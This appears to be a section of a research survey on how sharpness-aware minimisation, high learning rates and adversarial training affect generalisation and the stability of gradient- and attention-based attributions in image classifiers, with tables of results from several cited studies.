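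Theory suggests that flatness is informative only if confidence is limited. *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?* (2025) studies small networks with one input and finds arbitrarily flat solutions that fit the training data perfectly, so flatness alone cannot ensure generalisation. Flatness combined with low confidence does give a guarantee, which is tighter where the network is less certain. Gradient descent with a large learning rate can satisfy its limit on sharpness by making the function either smoother or more confident.

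Linear classifiers are an extreme case. *Too Sharp, Too Sure* (2026) points out that if a linear classifier can separate the classes perfectly, training with cross-entropy enlarges its weights without limit. As the weights grow, the Hessian tends to zero and the predictions become arbitrarily confident.

*Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?* (2026) notes that relative sharpness can change greatly with confidence or scaling even when the final classifier stays the same. So a change in relative sharpness during training does not show that flatness caused the network to generalise.

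### What scaling can say about SAM

The 2025 paper by Walter and colleagues includes no SAM-trained network in its main experiments or appendix. They chose scaling because it gives precise control over sharpness, but SAM changes the feature extractor as well as the last layer. SAM may also lower confidence, whereas scaling raises it. *Towards Understanding The Calibration Benefits of Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2025) proves that SAM implicitly favours less certain predictions during training, and reports that it brings a network's confidence closer to its accuracy. If so, SAM must lower sharpness by some means other than raising confidence. In language models, by contrast, Singh and colleagues found that SAM acts mostly through the logits.

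Flattening the last layer also does not reproduce SAM's accuracy gain. Han, Kleesiek and Kamp (2026), in *Probing SAM Perturbations Through Statistical Replay*, trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 without data augmentation. Late in training, validation accuracy averaged 80.5% with SAM and 76.7% with SGD. Penalising the trace or largest eigenvalue of the last layer's Hessian generally gave higher accuracy than SGD but much lower accuracy than SAM. Replacing SAM's uphill step with a random step of the same length gave 76.5%, about the same as SGD, so SAM's gain depends on the direction of the step.

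Han and colleagues did not measure robustness, but their results suggest that last-layer sharpness captures only part of what SAM does.

### Separating features from confidence

Walter and colleagues argue that measures based on the Hessian trace mix the stability of the features with the confidence of the classifier. High confidence can hide a feature extractor that is very sensitive to its input. They therefore call for new measures that assess stability and confidence separately.

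Two models can have the same relative sharpness at a point but differ greatly in their sensitivity to the input. For example, the one-dimensional feature extractors φ(x) = x and φ(x) = 100x − 99 both give 1 at x = 1. With the same last layer, they lead to the same prediction and the same relative sharpness there, although the second is 100 times more sensitive to its input. This is because the formula for relative sharpness includes the length of the features but not how quickly they change with the input.

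The weight factor is also partly arbitrary. Adding the same vector to every class's weights shifts all the logits equally, so the probabilities stay the same, but ‖w‖² can grow without limit. Opazo fixes this by subtracting the average weight vector from each class. The common convention of setting one class's weights to zero gives a relative sharpness that is, on average, twice that of the centred version, and the exact factor depends on the class chosen. A measure of how a network behaves should not depend on that choice.

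Opazo's corrected bound has separate terms for the gradient g, which reflects the error in the predicted probabilities relative to the correct label, the size of the last layer (D), and the sensitivity of the feature extractor (L). According to the 2024 paper, however, computing L exactly is NP-hard (no known method is fast enough for large networks), and bounds on L that hold for all inputs are usually too loose to be useful.

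## Stability of explanations under sharpness-aware training

A network with low sharpness can still respond strongly to small input changes. It may classify nearby images correctly while the attributions computed from its input gradients differ greatly between them. In experiments so far, SAM has made attributions more stable in some networks and less stable in others. Raising SGD's learning rate has stabilized them more reliably.

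### Why an attribution can change when the prediction does not

A prediction depends on the values of the logits, whereas a gradient-based attribution depends on their slopes. A function can keep almost the same value while its slope changes completely. Suppose that a network's logit margin near some image is

5 + x₁ + 0.001 sin(1000x₂),

where x₁ and x₂ are two pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1. The last term never changes the margin by more than 0.001, so it cannot affect the prediction. At x₂ = 0 the input gradient is (1, 1), and the attribution gives the two pixels equal scores. Raising x₂ by 0.0016, less than half an intensity level out of 255, changes the gradient to (1, 0), and the second pixel disappears from the attribution.

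The gradient in this example is never longer than about 1.4, but the input curvature reaches 1,000. The margin 100x₁ + 100x₂ has a much longer gradient and no curvature, so its attribution is the same at every input. In general, a small input change δ alters the gradient by about Hₓδ, where Hₓ is the input Hessian.

Software usually rescales an attribution before displaying it, so the gradient's direction matters more than its length. Only the component of Hₓδ perpendicular to the gradient changes that direction, and the angle of the change is roughly the component's length divided by the gradient's length. For a given curvature, a shorter gradient therefore makes the attribution less stable.

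### Short gradients with unstable directions

Earlier defences trained networks to reduce the ℓ2 distance between the gradients at nearby inputs, or the norm of the input Hessian, which limits that distance. Joo, Jeong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Robust Interpretation via Local Gradient Alignment*, point out that both quantities depend on the scale of the logits. Multiplying every logit by 0.1 cuts both tenfold but leaves the predicted classes and the rescaled attributions unchanged. They measure the angle α between the two gradients instead, and prove that for a small input change

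½(1 − cos α) ≤ ‖δ‖ · ‖Hₓ‖ / ‖∇ₓf(x + δ)‖,

leaving out higher-order terms. The scale of the logits cancels in this ratio.

An experiment with two-layer networks, trained on artificial data with two classes, shows that the gradients at two nearby points can become closer in ℓ2 distance while still pointing in very different directions. This happened in a network trained with MaxEnt, a regulariser that rewards uncertain predictions and that earlier work had linked to wide minima. The distance shrank mainly because both gradients became shorter.

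This is a single toy example, and it uses MaxEnt rather than SAM. But SAM could have a similar effect. It reduced the norm of the last layer's weights in a ResNet-18, and smaller last-layer weights tend to shorten the logits' input gradients without aligning them.

Joo and colleagues then trained larger networks with penalties on both the distance and the angle. They compared attributions for each test image before and after adding random noise of up to 16 intensity levels. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the average cosine similarity was 0.72 with ordinary training, 0.86 with a Hessian penalty, 0.91 with the distance penalty alone and 0.93 with both penalties. Clean accuracy fell from 94.0% to 93.0%. The distance penalty alone produced most of the improvement in similarity, so its dependence on scale seems to matter less in practice than in the toy example.

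An attribution can also be stable without being useful. When the angle penalty was too strong, the attributions were very stable, but they highlighted edges whatever the image contained and no longer identified the pixels that mattered to the prediction.

### From the learning rate to the input gradient

Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, propose a cheaper way to stabilise attributions, which is to train with ordinary SGD at a learning rate just below the point where training diverges. Their Proposition 1 compares networks trained at two constant learning rates. It states that, on average over SGD's noise, the network trained at the higher rate has an input Hessian with an equal or smaller largest eigenvalue, to within an approximation. The proposition assumes that:

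1. training has nearly converged and is in a stable state;
2. the loss has continuous second derivatives with respect to the weights and inputs;
3. a quantity c, which they call a layerwise signal-to-noise ratio, does not fall as the learning rate rises.

The argument combines two earlier results. For squared loss, at least, the trace of the weight Hessian is at most 2/η at a minimum where SGD is stable. The all-layer inequality of Dherin and colleagues then bounds the squared input gradient by that trace divided by c, where c is the sum T₁² + T₂² + … from the inequality, so the squared gradient is at most 2/(cη). A layer adds more to c if its incoming features are large relative to how much they change with the input, which is why they call c a signal-to-noise ratio.

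The argument depends mostly on the third assumption, because a higher learning rate would not tighten the bound if c fell as fast as 1/η. In the two-weight model from the first-layer argument, c does fall at the same rate as the sharpness. Mehrpanah and colleagues measured c in a three-layer network trained on handwritten digits, where it rose with the learning rate, most clearly late in training. They did not measure it in the larger networks or under SAM.

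Even if c never falls, the proof shows only that an upper limit on the curvature falls as the learning rate rises. The actual curvature lies below this limit by some gap, and the proof relies on the gap shrinking as the learning rate rises. But a shrinking gap brings the curvature closer to the limit, so the curvature can rise even while the limit falls. With c = 1, for example, a higher learning rate could lower the limit from 20 to 10 and shrink the gap from 15 to 2. The curvature would then rise from 5 to 8.

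The proof also says little about the gradient's direction. With two classes, let z be the logit margin and p the probability of the predicted class. The gradient and Hessian of the log-probability are

∇ log p = (1 − p)∇z

∇² log p = −p(1 − p)∇z∇zᵀ + (1 − p)∇²z.

With two classes, the first term of the Hessian can change only the gradient's length, so any change in its direction comes from the second term. (With more classes, the first term can also change the direction.) The proof drops the second term because its factor 1 − p is close to zero for a confident prediction. But the gradient contains the same factor, so ∇²z affects the gradient's direction just as much when the network is confident. Proposition 1 is therefore a better reason to expect shorter gradients than to expect more stable attributions, and the case for a high learning rate depends mainly on the experiments.

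### Results on Imagenette

The experiments used a sensitivity score based on the angle α between an image's attributions before and after an attack:

sensitivity = max over δ of [ 2 sin(α/2) − γ · (change in log-probabilities) ].

The score is close to 0 if the attribution keeps its direction and close to 2 if it reverses. A score of 0.61 corresponds to an angle of about 36°, and 0.10 to about 6°. The second term weakly penalizes attacks that change the prediction. With γ = 0.0001, a change of 10 in the log-probabilities adds a penalty of 0.001.

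Mehrpanah and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 and a ViT-B/16 (a vision transformer) from scratch on Imagenette. They stopped each run at a set training loss so that differences in fit would not distort the comparison. The table gives validation accuracy and the average sensitivity of the plain input gradient over 500 images. For the ResNet-50, it also gives the spread across images.

| Training | ResNet-50 accuracy | ResNet-50 sensitivity | ViT-B/16 accuracy | ViT-B/16 sensitivity |
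|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD, low learning rate | 77% | 0.61 ± 0.54 | 67% | 0.11 |
| SAM | 79% | 0.30 ± 0.54 | 66% | 0.10 |
| Adversarial training | 78% | 0.21 ± 0.29 | 68% | 0.08 |
| Input-gradient penalty | 84% | 0.11 ± 0.31 | 74% | 0.08 |
| SGD, high learning rate | 83% | 0.10 ± 0.24 | 73% | 0.07 |

SAM halved the ResNet-50's sensitivity, but the high learning rate cut it to a sixth. In the transformer, the difference between SAM and low-rate SGD was not statistically significant. Unlike SAM, the high learning rate added no computation per step. The input-gradient penalty made training about four times slower.

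The spread for SAM is larger than its average, which suggests that most attributions barely moved while a few changed greatly. The drop from 0.61 to 0.30 is still too large to come from the choice of test images, since each average has a standard error of about 0.02. But this error does not include variation between training runs.

A network can also have low sensitivity because it has lost the ability to classify its inputs. Replacing the ResNet-50's ReLUs with a smoother function after training cut sensitivity to 0.00 and accuracy to 10%, which is chance level for ten classes. Training with the smoother function from the start gave a sensitivity of 0.10 and 75% accuracy.

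### How fair the comparison with SAM is

In the ResNet-50 experiments, networks trained with SAM, adversarial training or the input-gradient penalty all used the baseline's learning rate of 0.005, while the high-rate network used 0.5. Mehrpanah and colleagues kept the rate low for these alternatives because several of them diverged at higher rates. They tuned each method's own setting, such as SAM's ρ, favouring models with higher validation accuracy. The results therefore do not show what SAM would add at a high learning rate, or how it would perform with a ρ chosen for stable attributions.

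The low learning rate may have limited SAM's effect. In the analysis by Wen and colleagues, SAM with learning rate η needs on the order of 1/(ηρ²) steps to drift towards flatter minima. For the ResNet-50, with ρ = 0.07, that is about 41,000 steps. For the transformer, with a learning rate of 0.001 and ρ = 0.01 (a fifth of the common default), it is 10 million. These are rough figures from a theory of full-batch training, but they suggest that SAM had little chance to move the transformer to a flatter minimum.

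The baseline was also weak. Its learning rate of 0.005 is low for a residual network trained with SGD, and the high-rate network was 6 points more accurate. The result may partly reflect a poor choice of learning rate for the baseline. The benefit is also limited, because sensitivity rose again at the highest rates tested.

The attack may have been too weak. It took only ten small steps and followed second derivatives, which don't capture the sudden changes of slope in a rectifier network. When Mehrpanah and colleagues replaced the attack with random input changes, the high-rate ResNet-50 had a sensitivity of 0.15, higher than the 0.10 found by the attack. A worst-case search should find a sensitivity at least as high as random changes of the same size do, so unless the random changes were larger, the attack missed the worst case and 0.10 is too low. Under random changes, SAM and the input-gradient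 penalty matched the high learning rate at 0.15, compared with 0.23 for the baseline.

### Other attribution methods and datasets

SAM's benefit in the ResNet-50 did not extend to every attribution method. Under attack, SAM lowered the sensitivity of Grad-CAM, which builds a coarse map from a late layer's features, from 0.22 to 0.12. But it raised the sensitivity of integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a path from a blank image to the real one, from 0.10 to 0.16. The sensitivity of three other methods changed by at most 0.01. The high learning rate lowered sensitivity for all six methods.

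The table extends the comparison to CIFAR-10 and STL10, a small set of 96-pixel images, again using the plain input gradient.

| Dataset and network | Baseline | SAM | Adversarial training | High learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette, ResNet-50 | 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Imagenette, ViT-B/16 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| STL10, ResNet-34 | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| STL10, ViT-Tiny | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.52 | 0.65 |
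| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| CIFAR-10, ViT-Tiny | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.15 |

SAM clearly helped in two of the six cases and made attributions less stable in two others. This fits Zhang and colleagues' earlier finding that SAM had a small and inconsistent effect on input curvature. Adversarial training and the high learning rate lowered the average in every case, although the high rate made little difference to the STL10 transformer, which had too few images to train reliably.

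### Attributions read from attention

A vision transformer divides an image into patches, and each attention layer computes weights that control how much information each patch receives from the others. Many explanation methods use these weights as the attribution. A softmax normally makes the weights sum to 1, and their entropy measures how evenly they are spread. For the 196 patches in a 224-pixel image, entropy ranges from 0, when one patch has all the weight, to about 5.28, when all patches have equal weight.

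Proposition 2 of Mehrpanah and colleagues concerns the lowest entropy a layer's attention weights can reach. Raising this minimum rules out some patterns of attention and permits no new ones, so the largest possible change in attention cannot grow. With two patches and a minimum of 0, an attack could in principle move the weights from (1, 0) to (0, 1), a distance of 1.41. With a minimum of 0.325, the most extreme patterns are (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), which are 1.13 apart. If the minimum is raised to the maximum entropy, only (0.5, 0.5) is possible, so the weights cannot change.

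Sharpness does not appear in this limit, so flatter weights need not make attention more stable. A high learning rate may even make it less stable, because it tends to enlarge the matrices that produce the attention weights, which lowers the minimum entropy. But the size of the input change does not appear in the limit either, so the proposition describes what an attack could do if it could produce any permitted attention pattern. A small attack may achieve much less.

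To test whether the softmax was responsible, Mehrpanah and colleagues also trained transformers with kernel attention, which applies GELU to the queries and keys, multiplies the results and leaves out the normalisation. The table gives the sensitivity of five attention-based attributions in ViT-B/16 on Imagenette, including rollout and flow, which trace attention through successive layers.

| Attribution | Softmax, baseline | Softmax, SAM | Softmax, high rate | Kernel, baseline | Kernel, SAM | Kernel, high rate |
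|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Mean over layers | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Rollout | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| Flow | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Attention with gradients | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 1.01 |

With softmax attention, the high learning rate made three of the five attributions much less stable, and SAM had almost no effect. The baseline's low scores are unimpressive because its average entropy was almost at the maximum, meaning its attention was nearly uniform and revealed little about which patches mattered.

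With kernel attention, the high learning rate made three attributions more stable and one less stable. SAM again had no consistent effect. Even at the high learning rate, four of the five attributions were less stable with kernel attention than in the softmax baseline, so kernel attention is more useful as a test of the theory than as a remedy. The improvement also depended on GELU. When four other functions were tried in its place, more concentrated attention was still associated with higher sensitivity, so normalisation cannot be the only obstacle.

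The CIFAR-10 results also complicate the theory. In a small transformer with softmax attention, SAM and the high learning rate each cut the last layer's sensitivity from 0.91 to 0.00, even though average entropy fell very slightly. Both also made the mean over layers more stable, but neither stabilised rollout. Methods that target flatness can therefore sometimes stabilise softmax attention, but on STL10 SAM made all five attention-based attributions less stable.

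### Whether robust classification implies robust explanation

A network that resists adversarial examples need not have stable attributions. In the first example above, a small attack cannot overcome a margin of about 5, but it can easily change the gradient. Stable attributions do not guarantee adversarial robustness either, because a linear classifier has the same gradient everywhere and can still be easy to fool. The two properties may still tend to occur together in trained networks.

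In *Are Classification Robustness and Explanation Robustness Really Strongly Correlated?*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024) argue that the two are not strongly correlated. The team, which is different from the Chen and colleagues who studied the first-layer bound, uses an attack that alters an image to make its attribution resemble that of another image. They then measure the squared distance between the two attributions and treat a larger distance as greater robustness.

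They first trained small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 using TRADES, with increasing weight on its robustness penalty. Robust accuracy rose from 0% to 34.9%. The distance remaining after the attack rose from 6.2 to 11.6 (in units of 10⁻⁷), but the distance before the attack also rose, from 10.4 to 18.6. The attack reduced the distance by 40% without the penalty and by 38% with the strongest penalty, so on this relative measure the attributions were hardly more robust.

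They then modified ordinary adversarial training by adding a term that either penalised or rewarded changes in the attribution under random noise. The table gives the results for the same kind of network.

| Training | Robust accuracy | Distance before attack | Distance after attack | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 35.1% | 16.9 | 6.9 | 59% |
| With changes penalised | 35.3% | 3.6 | 1.3 | 64% |
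| With changes rewarded | 34.9% | 19.0 | 7.6 | 60% |

Robust accuracy barely changed, while the distance remaining between the attacked explanation and its target varied sixfold. Chen and colleagues conclude that adversarial robustness and explanation robustness are not strongly correlated, and that flattening the attribution landscape makes explanations less robust. The first conclusion is better supported than the second, because penalising changes made the attributions of different images more alike. The attack therefore started much closer to its target, and the share of the gap it closed hardly changed.

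On the relative measure, the effect of adversarial training depended on the architecture. Compared with standard training on CIFAR-10, it raised the share closed from 40% to 59% in the small network but lowered it from 56% to 32% in a ResNet-18.

Robust accuracy stayed about the same in most of the other settings too, but some of the figures look unreliable. On FashionMNIST, the small adversarially trained network scored 74.0% under attack and 62.9% on clean images, although an attack that may leave an image unchanged should never raise accuracy.

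*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) also finds that adversarial training has mixed effects. The paper begins with a bound for a single unit f(x) = A(w·x), where A is a smooth activation function. An input change δ alters the unit's gradient by at most ‖w‖²‖δ‖ times the greatest curvature of A. This bound links curvature to stability, but it cannot explain changes in the gradient's direction, because the gradient of such a unit always lies along w.

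Their experiments compared standard and adversarial training on FashionMNIST, CIFAR-10 and Imagenette. Adversarial training concentrated the attributions on fewer pixels and made them more stable when random noise left the predicted class unchanged. But it worsened relative output stability, a score that divides the change in the attribution by the change in the logits (lower is better). For the plain gradient, this score rose from 11.03 to 13.12 on FashionMNIST, from 2.33 to 2.55 on CIFAR-10 and from 2.74 to 2.88 on Imagenette.

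Bhusal and colleagues take this as a sign that explanations can fluctuate even when the output hardly changes. But adversarial training is designed to make the output change less, which shrinks the score's denominator. The score could therefore get worse even if the attributions had become more stable, as they did under random noise.

Blurring the features in an early layer during adversarial training brought the score partly back down, to 11.77, 2.54 and 2.77, and kept most of the sparsity. In a study of 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision, 58% found attributions from the blurred networks the easiest to understand, while 27% chose ordinary adversarial training and 15% chose standard training. The students judged how clear and convincing the attributions were, not whether the attributions correctly identified the pixels the network relied on. A separate test on CIFAR-10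 assessed this by removing the highest-scoring pixels and measuring the effect on accuracy. It gave similar results for adversarial training with and without blurring.
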